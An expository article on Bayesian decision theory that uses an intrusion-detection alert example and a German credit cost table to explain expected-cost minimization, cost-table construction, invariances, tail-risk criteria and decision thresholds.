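# Choosing Actions by Minimum Expected Cost in Bayesian Decision Theory

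## States, actions and costs

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing an action when a relevant fact is uncertain. The decision maker assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a cost to each action in each state, then takes the action whose average cost, weighted by those probabilities, is lowest. Statisticians built the theory in the middle of the twentieth century. People now use it in computer security, medicine and lending, where someone has to act on an alarm, a diagnosis or a score that could be wrong.

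In a small example from computer security, a company's server receives traffic from an internet address. The address has two possible states, benign or attacking, and the defender doesn't know which is true. The defender has three possible actions: do nothing, call an administrator, or block the address. Doing nothing costs 0 if the address is benign and 100 if it is attacking. Calling costs 5 if the address is benign, for staff time, and 15 if it is attacking, for the same time plus any damage done before the administrator steps in. Blocking costs 30 if the address is benign, because a legitimate user loses access, and 0 if it is attacking.

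| Action | Address is benign | Address is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Call an administrator | 5 | 15 |
| Block the address | 30 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. They could stand for dollars or for minutes of lost service, provided that every cell uses the same unit.

### What the address is, and what to do about it

An address can be in one of two states, benign or attacking, and the defender can take one of three actions: do nothing, call an administrator, or block the address. People easily confuse states with actions because in the simplest problems each state has one matching action, such as blocking an attacking address and leaving a benign one alone. Here, calling an administrator corresponds to neither state.

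The three actions come from *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris, 2008). Intrusion detection means spotting attacks in network traffic, and classifiers (programs that assign each case to a class) do much of it. A missed attack (an attack the defender treats as benign) usually costs far more than a false alarm (a benign event the defender treats as an attack), and the paper is about making classifiers account for that difference. In most of the paper, the possible decisions are the classes themselves, so the cost table is square, with an entry for predicting class i when the true class is j. In the closing discussion, though, Mitrokotsa and colleagues remark that the actions need not be the same as the classes, and they give "Do nothing", "Call Administrator" and "Block IP Address" as examples. They don't assign costs to these actions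 or include them in their experiment.

They also suggested treating intrusion detection as a sequential problem, in which each decision would depend on past observations and decisions as well as on the current observation. They expected this to make systems more flexible and to save designers the work of finding the best time window over which to collect packet statistics. The suggestion appears in a few sentences about future work, and the paper does not test it.

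Two of the three authors later studied the response side of the problem. In *Near-Optimal Blacklisting*, Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa (2012) ask when a network operator should expel a suspicious member. They stress that this is "not an intrusion detection problem"; it starts from the detector's output. The distinction between states and actions is now textbook material in machine learning more broadly. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) write the cost as a function of the true class and the decision, and note that the set of decisions can differ from the set of classes, for example when a system has the option to abstain.

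Calling an administrator is never the best action for a defender who knows whether the address is benign or attacking. If it is benign, doing nothing costs 0 and calling costs 5; if it is attacking, blocking costs 0 and calling costs 15. Calling is therefore worth considering only under uncertainty, and a defender who first settles on a class and then acts as if it were certain will never call. A decision can usually be read as accepting the hypothesis that the truth is one of the cases in which that decision is best. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) noted that this reading becomes "meaningless" for a decision that is best in no case, but he kept such decisions in the theory.

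(An in-between action can also be useless. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Theoretic Framework*, a set of lecture notes, has a table with two states of the economy and five investment programs. The third program gains 1 in either economy and is best in neither, much like the call. Yet an investor who minimizes expected loss never picks it. The second program, which gains 4 in a good economy and nothing in a bad one, beats it whenever the probability of a good economy is above 1/4. The fourth, which loses 2 in a good economy and gains 6 in a bad one, beats it whenever that probability is below 5/8. Between them those ranges cover everything. Whether a cautious middle option is any good depends on the numbers.)

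### The terms and the formula

A *state* is one possibility for the unknown fact that matters to the decision; here the states are benign and attacking. In classification, a state is also called a class. The list of states must cover every possibility, and exactly one state is true. An *action* is something the decision maker can do. An *observation* is evidence that arrives before the decision, here whether a detector has raised an alert about the address. The *cost table* has one row per action and one column per state. The entry for action a in state s is written C(a, s), so C(block, benign) is 30.

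The *base rate*, or prior, is the probability of a state before the defender takes the current observation into account. Suppose 5 percent of the addresses reaching this server are attacking, so the base rate of attack is 0.05. The *posterior*, written P(s | x), is the probability of state s given observation x.

The *expected cost* of an action is the average of its costs over the states, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

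expected cost of a given x = Σₛ P(s | x) × C(a, s)

The sign Σₛ means "add up over all states s". The *Bayes action* is the action with the smallest sum, and if two actions tie, either can be chosen. Mitrokotsa and colleagues use the same formula, with class labels in place of actions.

Ordinary classification is a special case in which the actions are labels, for example "benign" and "attacking", a correct label costs 0, and any wrong label costs 1. The expected cost of a label is then the probability that it is wrong, so the Bayes action is to announce the most probable class. With other actions or costs, the most probable class may be a poor guide to what to do.

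### One alert, worked through

The detector is imperfect. Suppose that it raises an alert with probability 0.8 if the address is attacking and with probability 0.1 if it is benign. What the defender wants is the reverse: the probability of an attack given an alert. Bayes' theorem turns the one into the other:

P(attacking | alert) = P(alert | attacking) × P(attacking) / P(alert)

The numerator is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The denominator is the total probability of an alert, from either an attacker or a benign address, which is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135. Dividing gives 0.296, or about 0.30.

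Out of 1,000 addresses, 50 are attacking and 950 are benign. The detector flags 40 of the attacking addresses and 95 of the benign ones, so only 40 of its 135 alerts are real. Most of the alerts are false, even though the detector classifies most addresses of each kind correctly, because benign addresses far outnumber attacking ones.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alert, the odds of attack are 1 to 19. An alert is 8 times as likely during an attack as otherwise (0.8 versus 0.1), so the odds become 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 0.30. If no alert comes, the probability of attack falls from 0.05 to about 0.01.

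Putting these posteriors into the formula gives the expected cost of each action:

| Action | Before observing (attack 0.05) | After an alert (attack 0.30) | After no alert (attack 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.00 | 29.63 | 1.16 |
| Call an administrator | 5.50 | 7.96 | 5.12 |
| Block the address | 28.50 | 21.11 | 29.65 |

After an alert, a call costs 5 with probability 0.704 and 15 with probability 0.296, so its expected cost is 7.96. The defender should call after an alert and do nothing otherwise. The expected costs are calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

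The address was probably benign before the alert, and it is still benign afterward with a probability of about 70 percent. Wald works through the case in which the only choice is which of two hypotheses to accept, and any mistake costs 1. His rule compares how strongly the evidence favors a hypothesis with the prior odds against it. Here the alert favors an attack by a factor of 8, but the prior odds against one are 19 to 1, so the rule classifies the address as benign with or without the alert. A defender who acted on that classification would do nothing, at an expected cost of 29.63, when calling has an expected cost of 7.96. The alert did change which action has the lowest expected cost, because it raised the probability of attack above the threshold at which calling has a lower expected cost than doing nothing.

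Ferrer and Ramos point out that choosing the action with the lowest expected cost after each observation also gives the rule with the lowest expected cost overall. In the example, a rule names one of three actions for an alert and one of three for no alert, so there are nine possible rules. "Call on an alert, otherwise do nothing" costs 2.075 per address on average, and no other rule costs less. "Block on an alert, otherwise do nothing" costs 3.85, and never doing anything costs 5.

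The number of decision rules grows quickly with the number of possible observations, so it helps to work with one observation at a time. In an example from Chernoff and Moses's introductory textbook *Elementary Decision Theory* (1959), an electrical contractor must choose among three thicknesses of wire for a house. The contractor asks the future occupant how much current the family uses and gets one of four answers. A rule assigns a thickness to each answer, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules. With posteriors, the contractor can wait for the answer and then compare the expected costs of the three thicknesses.

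### Where the theory comes from

Before the Second World War, statistical theory dealt mostly with testing hypotheses and estimating quantities from experiments whose size the experimenter fixed in advance. Among the exceptions, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson considered a test with a third verdict, "no choice", in 1933. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, outlined a theory for any set of possible decisions in 1939, and in papers of 1947 and 1949 he extended it to experiments that proceed in stages, with one observation at each stage. His 1950 book dropped the limit of one observation per stage, so that the choice of what to observe next became part of the decision problem. Chernoff and Moses credit him with formulating statistics as decision making under uncertainty. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, had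 meanwhile studied a chooser who at each stage either stops and acts or gathers more information at a cost. Wald thought that in many problems a prior either doesn't exist or is unknown to the experimenter, and he studied Bayes rules mainly because of a theorem: under fairly weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule for some prior, there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Leonard Savage, in 1954, gave the prior a firmer basis by treating probability as a measure of one person's confidence, subject to rules of consistency. (His example was a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Like calling the administrator, breaking the sixth into a saucer first is best in neither state.) DeGroot's *Optimal Statistical Decisions*, published in 1970, covers both single and sequential decisions, with chapters on optimal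 stopping and on the sequential choice of experiments. Mitrokotsa and colleagues cite it for the general theory of optimal decisions, and again when they suggest treating intrusion detection as a sequential problem.

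## How the cost table is built

Each of the six numbers in the defender's table represents some harm or some work. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) sorts the costs of intrusion detection into types that help fill in the table. *Damage cost* is the harm an attack does if nobody stops it. *Response cost* is the burden of acting on an alarm, including staff time and any downtime for repairs. *Operational cost* is the computing time needed to analyze traffic. The paper also includes a *penalty* for treating a legitimate event as an attack, because the response may cut off a legitimate user.

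In the running example, the 100 for doing nothing about an attacker is damage, and the 30 for blocking a benign address is a penalty. The 15 for calling an administrator about an attacker is 10 of damage plus a response cost of 5, which assumes the administrator isn't overloaded. Blocking is automatic, so the example gives it no response cost. The table omits operational cost because the detector has already done its analysis by the time the defender chooses, so that cost is the same whichever action follows.

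### Damage, response and the chance of being wrong

Lee and colleagues gave each type of attack a base damage and a base response cost, and multiplied both by the importance of the target: 5 for a firewall, 4 for a mail or web server, 2 for a Unix workstation, and 1 for a Windows machine. A denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable, has a base damage of 30, so the damage is 150 for a firewall and 60 for a Unix workstation. The units are relative because the risk-analysis literature led Lee and colleagues to doubt that every factor could be expressed in dollars. They warn that each organization needs its own figures.

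The rule is to respond to an attack only if the damage would exceed the cost of responding. A remote root attack, in which an intruder on another machine gains full control, has a damage of 100 and a response cost of 60, so it warrants a response. A simple probe, such as a fast scan for open ports, has a damage of 2 and a response cost of 5, so a correctly identified probe should only be logged.

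Lee and colleagues suggest putting damage and response on a common scale by first deciding which attacks to ignore, then choosing a response cost high enough to produce that result. This is a sensible way to get numbers from people who know their policy but not their costs. However, it makes the conclusion about probes partly an input, so the table can't serve as evidence for the policy.

Their comparison also takes the detector's report as true. Let q be the probability that the attack is real, D the damage, R the response cost and P the penalty for disrupting a legitimate user, and suppose that a response prevents all the damage. Ignoring the alarm has expected cost qD. Responding costs R for certain, plus P if the event was legitimate, so its expected cost is R + (1 − q)P. Responding is cheaper when

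q > (R + P) / (D + P)

Lee and colleagues don't put a number on the penalty, but they suggest that cutting off a connection could count as a denial-of-service attack on the same resource. Taking their base figure of 30 for P gives these results:

| Attack | Damage | Response | Respond when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access, from a remote machine | 100 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Root access, from a local account | 100 | 40 | 0.54 |
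| User access, in several steps | 50 | 40 | 0.88 |
| User access, in one step | 50 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Denial of service, by flooding | 30 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Denial of service, by crashing | 30 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Probe, simple | 2 | 5 | never |
| Probe, slow and stealthy | 2 | 7 | never |

For a simple probe, the formula gives 35/32, which is more than 1, so no level of confidence justifies a response. When q is 1, the formula reduces to the original rule, which compares only R and D, but when q is lower, the penalty matters a great deal. In the running example, the probability after an alert is 0.30, which is too low to justify any of these responses, even against a suspected root attack.

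A response is worth less if it comes too late to prevent all the damage. If a fifth of the damage from a remote root attack happens anyway, the response saves 80 instead of 100, and the required probability rises from 0.69 to 0.82. If two fifths happens anyway, the required probability reaches 1.

Lee and colleagues tested their rule on data from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which the organizers injected attacks into a simulated military network over seven weeks. On their scale, ignoring every attack in the test portion would have cost 38,256, and perfect detection combined with the log-only rule would have cost 24,046. Six detectors cost between 24,646 and 25,776 when they followed the rule, and between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to every attack they reported, so the rule saved a little under 2,500 for each detector. Probes are the only attacks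 in the table that cost more to answer than to ignore, so the saving came from leaving them alone, and its size depends on figures the researchers chose. The test also illustrates, in a small way, why accuracy is the wrong target, because the detector with the lowest error rate, 0.085 percent, cost slightly more than one with an error rate of 0.122 percent.

### A disputed table for loans

Researchers in machine learning often practice on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* page distributes the data along with a cost table and tells users that they must apply it. The table charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid:

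| Action | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Approve | 5 | 0 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, called this table logically contradictory. If the bank refuses a loan, its cash position is the same whoever the applicant was, so both entries in the "refuse" row should be equal. The 1 in that row is a missed profit, while the 5 is a loss of actual money, and Elkan objects that the table measures them from different baselines.

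He tests the criticized table by doing the accounts for two groups of four customers. In the first group, the bank approves one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each. It earns 1 and loses 5, a net change of −4. In the second group, the bank approves four good customers and earns 4. Any proper accounting method should give a difference of 8 between the groups. The table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

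The arithmetic is right. Whether the table leads to bad loans is a separate matter, and it is easy to check. A table of cash results, with profits as negative costs, looks like this:

| Action | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | 5 | −1 |

Adding 1 to both entries in the cash table's "would repay" column produces the criticized table. Let p be the probability of default. With the cash table, approving has an expected cost of 5p − (1 − p) and refusing costs 0. With the criticized table, the expected costs are 5p for approving and 1 − p for refusing. In both cases the bank should approve when p is below 1/6.

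The missing 2 in Elkan's accounts has the same explanation. The criticized table adds a charge of 1 for every customer who would repay, whether or not the bank lends to them. The first group has two such customers and the second has four, so the charge narrows the gap by 2. For a fixed set of applicants, the charge is the same under every lending policy and cancels out when policies are compared. The fault matters when a bank compares totals for different sets of applicants, such as those from different years. It would also matter if the bank used the table to decide whether to advertise for customers, because no entry is negative and so an extra applicant could never lower the total cost.

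The table is still in use. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, works through it and gives the ideal cutoff as 1/5, citing Elkan. Elkan's formula actually gives 1/6, because costs of 1 and 5 correspond to odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of 1 in 6. The error affects some decisions. For an applicant with an 18 percent chance of default, the 1/5 cutoff leads to approval, with an expected cost of 0.90, while the 1/6 cutoff leads to refusal, with an expected cost of 0.82.

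### Changes that leave the choice alone

The credit example is a case of a general rule. Adding a constant kₛ to every entry in the column for each state s doesn't change the ranking of the actions, even if the constant differs between columns. Every action's expected cost rises by the same amount, Σₛ P(s | x) × kₛ, because this sum doesn't depend on the action. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number also preserves the ranking, so it doesn't matter whether the defender counts in dollars or cents. For the same reason, a target's importance drops out of the formula for q above if it multiplies damage, response and penalty alike.

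Elkan lists two changes to the table that leave the decision the same, which are multiplying every entry by a positive constant and adding one constant to every entry. The column rule is more permissive because it allows a different constant to be added to each column. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves the rule for two-by-two tables, and *Cost Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data* (2015) gives a version for any number of classes. The rule also helps explain why only one quantity, the cutoff probability, affects the decision when a two-by-two table has four numbers, which Elkan found odd. Shifting each column to start at zero removes two of the numbers, and choosing the unit removes a third.

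Some changes to the table can change which action is chosen. Adding a constant to a single row raises or lowers that action's expected cost relative to the others. Multiplying a single column has the same effect as changing the odds of that state. The rule for columns also assumes that the action doesn't influence which state is true. If refusing loans changed who would default, the added constants would no longer cancel.

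The most useful shift is to subtract the smallest entry in each column from every entry in that column. This gives a table of *regret*, the extra cost of an action compared with the best action for the true state. The criticized credit table is the regret table for the cash table, so it is coherent as long as everyone reads its entries as regret. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to score classifiers, with perfect prediction as the zero point. The defender's table is already in this form, since its benign column has a 0 for doing nothing and its attacking column has a 0 for blocking. If every attack also added 20 in paperwork costs whatever the defender did, the attacking column would be 120, 35 and 20, and the defender would make the same choices.

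A cost table used only to choose between actions can leave out any cost that all the actions share, but a budget has to include those costs.

One table may not fit every case. *Example Dependent Cost Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* points out that loans differ in amount, term and interest rate, so the costs differ between customers. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a legitimate transaction of x dollars earns the bank 2 percent of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of x. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should then approve when the probability of fraud is below (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). This threshold is about 40 percent for a $10 purchase, 15 percent for $100 and 4 percent for $1,000.

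The two values for refusal are guesses. A similar table in scikit-learn's tutorial uses a gain of €50 for refusing a fraudulent transaction and a loss of €5 for refusing a legitimate one. The tutorial says such values are "not trivial to define". For a transaction of 100, those numbers lower the cutoff from 15 percent to about 4.5 percent.

### Why anyone should average

Calling after an alert has an average cost of 7.96, though no single call costs that amount. The oldest defense of using averages is that, by the laws of large numbers, the average cost over many independent, similar cases is very likely to be close to the expected cost. Over 1,000 independent alerts, a defender who always did nothing would almost certainly have an average cost between 25 and 35 per alert, and one who always called would have an average close to 8.

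The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives three objections to this argument. Many decisions, such as whom to marry, come up only once or a few times. The cases may not be independent, either in their probabilities or in how much they matter together. A very likely result is still not certain, no matter how long the run. The second objection has some force in computer security, where one attacker may control hundreds of addresses, so a defender who misjudges one misjudges them all on the same day.

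Another defense of minimizing expected cost doesn't depend on repeating the decision many times. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. They assumed, among other things, that a person can compare any two lotteries, never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and doesn't reverse a preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third prize. They proved that anyone who meets such conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of some numerical scale, called utility. Savage started from preferences among actions and derived both the probabilities and the utilities.

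People dispute the conditions. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, someone wears a machine with 1,000 settings. Each step up earns them money and adds a shock too small to notice. It can seem reasonable to take each step and still prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000, but those preferences are circular. Savage's proof also requires some very strange actions, including one that produces total bliss in every state of the world, even one in which a meteor has killed everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rival theories notes that some critics reject the averaging rule, while others reject the utilities or the probabilities.

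For someone building a cost table, the theorems are mostly useful for understanding what the numbers mean. The numbers to average measure how bad each outcome is to the person choosing, rather than dollars lost, on a scale that is fixed except for its unit and zero point. The defender's costs of 30 for blocking a legitimate user and 100 for an unchecked attack mean that blocking a legitimate user for certain is exactly as bad as a 30 percent chance of an unchecked attack and a 70 percent chance of no cost. A defender who wouldn't accept that exchange has the wrong numbers in the table.

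### Ruinous losses

People commonly criticize expected cost because a good average can conceal a small chance of disaster. This criticism is often justified when the entries are in money. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli gave the example of a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average prize is 10,000 ducats. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 for the ticket, but a pauper should not, because the same sum matters more to someone who can't afford to lose it.

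The remedy is to enter disutility, meaning how bad the outcome is, instead of money. Suppose that the damage from an attack would bankrupt the company, and that on reflection the defender considers this ten times as bad as the original 100. The entry for doing nothing about an attacker becomes 1,000, and the rule for averaging stays the same. Before any observation, with a 5 percent probability of attack, the expected cost is 50 for doing nothing and 5.50 for calling. Even after the detector stays silent, the expected costs are 11.56 for doing nothing and 5.12 for calling, so the defender should call about every address.

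Some decision makers want more protection against bad outcomes than the table's entries provide. A popular criterion is *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary expected cost, and as α shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst possible cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to minimize it for investment portfolios (*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, 2000), and banking regulators use it (Godbout and Durand, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025).

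Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, describe an equivalent way to calculate conditional value at risk. It is the highest expected cost an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities, if no probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/α. If α is 0.5 and the probability of attack is 0.05, the opponent can raise that probability to 0.10. The expected cost of doing nothing then rises from 5 to 10, and the expected cost of calling rises from 5.50 to 6. Even before seeing any evidence, the defender should now call rather than do nothing.

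Under this criterion, the opponent picks the worst state separately for each action: an attack if the defender does nothing, a benign address if the defender blocks. When α is very small, the defender therefore compares the worst entry in each row, which is 100 for doing nothing, 15 for calling and 30 for blocking. Calling has the lowest of these, so the defender should call almost regardless of the evidence. If the probability of attack is 80 percent, blocking has the lowest expected cost, at 6 against 13 for calling. With α = 0.1, however, the costs become 30 for blocking and 15 for calling, so the defender should call.

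The rule about adding constants to columns also fails. Suppose a loan applicant has a 9 percent chance of default and α is again 0.5. In the cash table, approving scores 5 × 0.18 − 1 × 0.82 = 0.08 and refusing scores 0, so the bank refuses. In the criticized table, approving scores 0.90 and refusing scores 1, so the bank approves. Elkan's objection therefore matters to a bank that minimizes tail cost, though not to one that minimizes average cost.

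The criterion has another drawback when there is a series of decisions. A plan that is best at the outset may stop being best partway through, and the best plan can depend on all past events, even when minimizing expected cost would require knowing only the current state. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm for such problems, but in 2023 other researchers found cases in which it returns the wrong plan. Godbout and Durand traced the error and proved that, in the algorithm's framework, there may be no single policy that is best for every value of α.

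A defender who finds minimizing expected cost too reckless has usually set the cost of the disaster too low. For most cost tables, the better first step is therefore to recheck the large entries.

### Costs known only as ranges

Few people can say whether an unchecked attack would cost 100 or 150, but they may not need to. Expected cost is a weighted sum, so it is easy to calculate how much an entry can change before a different action has the lowest expected cost.

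After an alert, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.296 times the damage, so calling, at 7.96, is better if the damage is above about 27. After no alert, the probability of attack is only 0.0116, and doing nothing is best if the damage is below about 442. If the other entries in the table stay the same, the rule "call on an alert, otherwise do nothing" is right for any damage between about 27 and 442. A defender can therefore choose this rule with only a rough estimate of the damage, such as 50 to 300.

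Before any observation, the choice is more sensitive to errors in the damage figure. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 5.00 and calling has 5.50, and the two would be equal if the damage were 110. An error of about 10 percent can therefore change which action is better, but the two expected costs are so close near that point that choosing the wrong action adds little.

Several entries can vary at once. Suppose the damage lies between 50 and 200, the cost of blocking a legitimate user between 20 and 60, and the staff time for a call between 2 and 10. The combination least favorable to calling is staff time of 10, damage of 50 and a blocking cost of 20. Even then, calling has an expected cost of 12.96, compared with 14.07 for blocking and 14.81 for doing nothing, so calling is the best action after an alert throughout these ranges.

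When the choice changes within the range, the decision maker needs another way to settle it. Someone who can put probabilities on the possible costs can replace each uncertain entry with its average, provided the average is taken separately for each state. Someone who can't may prefer to guard against the worst table in the range. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) shows how to build a classifier that minimizes the highest total cost over several candidate tables, by solving a series of ordinary problems with one or two tables each. The drawback is that the least favorable table determines the result, even if nobody thinks that table is likely.

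Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, to women whose estimated risk is high enough, but Flores and colleagues found recommended cutoffs of 1.66, 2 and 3 percent. A cutoff of 1.66 percent implies that the regret from a missed cancer is about 59 times the regret from an unnecessary treatment, while a cutoff of 3 percent implies a ratio of about 32. The choice among these cutoffs changes the decision only for women whose estimated risk is between 1.66 and 3 percent.

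The range of cutoffs also affects which model to use. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had adjusted for a 2 percent cutoff. On the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, the adjusted model was the worst, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. The Brier score equals the average regret over all cutoffs from 0 to 100 percent, including many that no doctor would consider. When Flores and colleagues averaged the regret only over cutoffs from 1.66 to 3 percent, the adjusted model was best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

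Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness*, found that changing only the relative cost of the two classification errors can reverse which of two training samples yields the classifier with the lower expected cost. They compared a fully labeled sample with one missing some labels, in a pattern that carries information about the classes. In their application to gastrointestinal lesions, they varied the costs instead of estimating the true ones, and reported how the comparison changed.

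## How the cheapest action is found

Finding the Bayes action means computing a probability-weighted sum of costs for each action and choosing the action with the smallest sum. This takes six multiplications for the defender's table and 1,000 for a table with 50 actions and 20 states. Both are trivial for a computer, so nearly all the work in practice is in determining the costs and probabilities.

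### Why one case at a time is enough

Choosing the cheapest action for each address separately also gives the lowest average cost over all addresses, as Ferrer and Ramos point out, and the proof is short. Let d be any decision rule, with d(x) the action it gives after observation x, and let P(x) be the probability of that observation. The overall expected cost of the rule is

Σₓ P(x) × [ Σₛ P(s | x) × C(d(x), s) ]

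The bracket is the expected cost of the action d(x) taken after observing x, so it doesn't depend on what the rule does after other observations. Replacing d(x) with the Bayes action for every x lowers each bracket or leaves it the same, because the Bayes action has the lowest expected cost after that observation. Since no P(x) is negative, the whole sum also falls or stays the same. Because d could be any rule, no rule has a lower overall cost than the one that always takes the Bayes action.

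In the running example, alerts contribute 0.135 × 7.96 = 1.075 to the sum and the absence of an alert contributes 0.865 × 1.16 = 1.00. The total, 2.075 per address, is the lowest among the nine possible rules.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the same argument for predicting one of two labels and states the assumption that nothing constrains the predictor. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, extends the result to general losses and to rules that pick an action at random. Randomizing can't help because the expected cost of a random pick is an average of the actions' expected costs, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

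The assumption about constraints sometimes fails in practice. Suppose the administrator has time for calls about only 5 percent of addresses, while alerts arrive for 13.5 percent. A call about one address now uses time that another might need, so the brackets are no longer independent. The defender should call about as many alerts as the limit allows and block the remaining addresses, at an expected cost of 21.11 each, even though this treats addresses with identical evidence differently.

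### Where the cheapest action changes

Let p be the probability that the address is attacking, given everything the defender has observed. The three expected costs are

- do nothing: 100p
- call an administrator: 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p
- block the address: 30(1 − p)

Plotted against p, the expected costs of the three actions are straight lines. The line for doing nothing rises from 0 to 100, the line for calling rises from 5 to 15, and the line for blocking falls from 30 to 0. The defender minimizes expected cost by choosing the action whose line is lowest at a given p. The lowest segments together form the *lower envelope*. From left to right, it follows the line for doing nothing up to 5.56, the line for calling up to 11.25, and the line for blocking down to 0.

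The two corners are the thresholds. Doing nothing and calling cost the same when 100p = 5 + 10p, which gives p = 5/90, or about 0.056. Calling and blocking cost the same when 5 + 10p = 30(1 − p), which gives p = 0.625. So the defender does nothing below 0.056, calls between 0.056 and 0.625, and blocks above 0.625. (The lines for doing nothing and blocking also cross, at p = 0.231 and a height of 23.1, but calling costs only 7.3 there, so the crossing has no effect on the decision.)

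The envelope peaks at a probability of 0.625, where the best action's expected cost is highest. That cost is lower, at 10, when the probability is 0.5 and the defender is most unsure about the address.

Suppose p = 0.3, roughly the posterior after an alert. A defender who acts on the more likely label treats the address as benign and does nothing, at an expected cost of 30. A defender who compares expected costs, but considers only doing nothing and blocking, blocks at an expected cost of 21. A defender who also considers calling chooses to call, at an expected cost of 8. Comparing expected costs therefore saves 9, and adding calling as an option saves another 13.

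It can be best to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable, which Elkan calls the essence of cost-sensitive decisions. Blocking at p = 0.3 is an example, where a bank may sensibly refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

### What a label leaves out

Here are five addresses with different posteriors, and what a defender should do about each:

| Probability of attack | Likelier label | Do nothing | Call | Block | Cheapest action |
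|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | benign | 2.0 | 5.2 | 29.4 | do nothing |
| 0.20 | benign | 20.0 | 7.0 | 24.0 | call |
| 0.45 | benign | 45.0 | 9.5 | 16.5 | call |
| 0.60 | attacking | 60.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | call |
| 0.90 | attacking | 90.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | block |

Of the three addresses labeled "benign", one should be left alone and two need a call. Of the two labeled "attacking", one needs a call and one should be blocked. A rule that assigns one action to each label therefore can't get all five right.

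A label is as useful to the defender as the exact posterior if the same action has the lowest expected cost at every posterior the label covers. Cutting the probabilities at 0.056 and 0.625 gives three labels that meet this condition. A single cut at 0.5, which labels each address by its likelier state, does not. The detector in the running example produces only two posteriors, about 0.30 and 0.01, so the labels "alert" and "no alert" work as well as the exact numbers. The likelier-state label is "benign" for both, so a defender who received only that label would be back to an expected cost of 5.00 per address.

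In *Bins*, Whitmeyer (2026) studies what to do when the number of labels is limited. Someone sorts posteriors into k labeled bins, and the person who receives a label knows only the average posterior in that bin. Whitmeyer proves that, for a given decision, the best bins come from choosing k actions and grouping the posteriors by which of those actions has the lowest expected cost. The proof assumes that the posteriors are spread out smoothly and that at least k actions are worth using. A designer with only two labels should therefore pick two actions and divide the posteriors where those actions have equal expected cost.

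Which two labels to keep depends on how often each posterior occurs. If every value of p from 0 to 1 were equally common, the three-label scheme would have an average cost of 7.05. The best two-label scheme would call below 0.625 and block above it, at an average cost of 7.19. Doing nothing below 0.056 and calling above it would cost 9.86. In real traffic, most posteriors are close to zero, where doing nothing has almost no cost and a call still costs 5, so the scheme that cuts at 0.056 is probably better.

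Under the same assumption, the ordinary cut at 0.5 has an expected cost of 7.50 if the defender understands that "benign" means an average attack probability of 25 percent and calls about those addresses. The expected cost rises to 16.25 if the defender takes the labels at face value, ignoring every address marked benign and blocking the rest. The damage here comes mostly from treating the label as a certainty, and much less from the label's crudeness. Passing on the probability avoids both problems and lets the defender change the cost table later.

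### The threshold for two actions

With only two actions, there is a formula for the threshold. Elkan gave it in 2001, and LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it line by line. Call the actions "respond" and "ignore". Responding is at least as cheap as ignoring when

(1 − p) × C(respond, benign) + p × C(respond, attacking) ≤ (1 − p) × C(ignore, benign) + p × C(ignore, attacking)

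Collect the terms for each state. Let F be the extra cost of responding when the address is benign, C(respond, benign) − C(ignore, benign). Let M be the extra cost of ignoring when it is attacking, C(ignore, attacking) − C(respond, attacking). The inequality becomes (1 − p)F ≤ pM, and so

respond when p ≥ F / (F + M)

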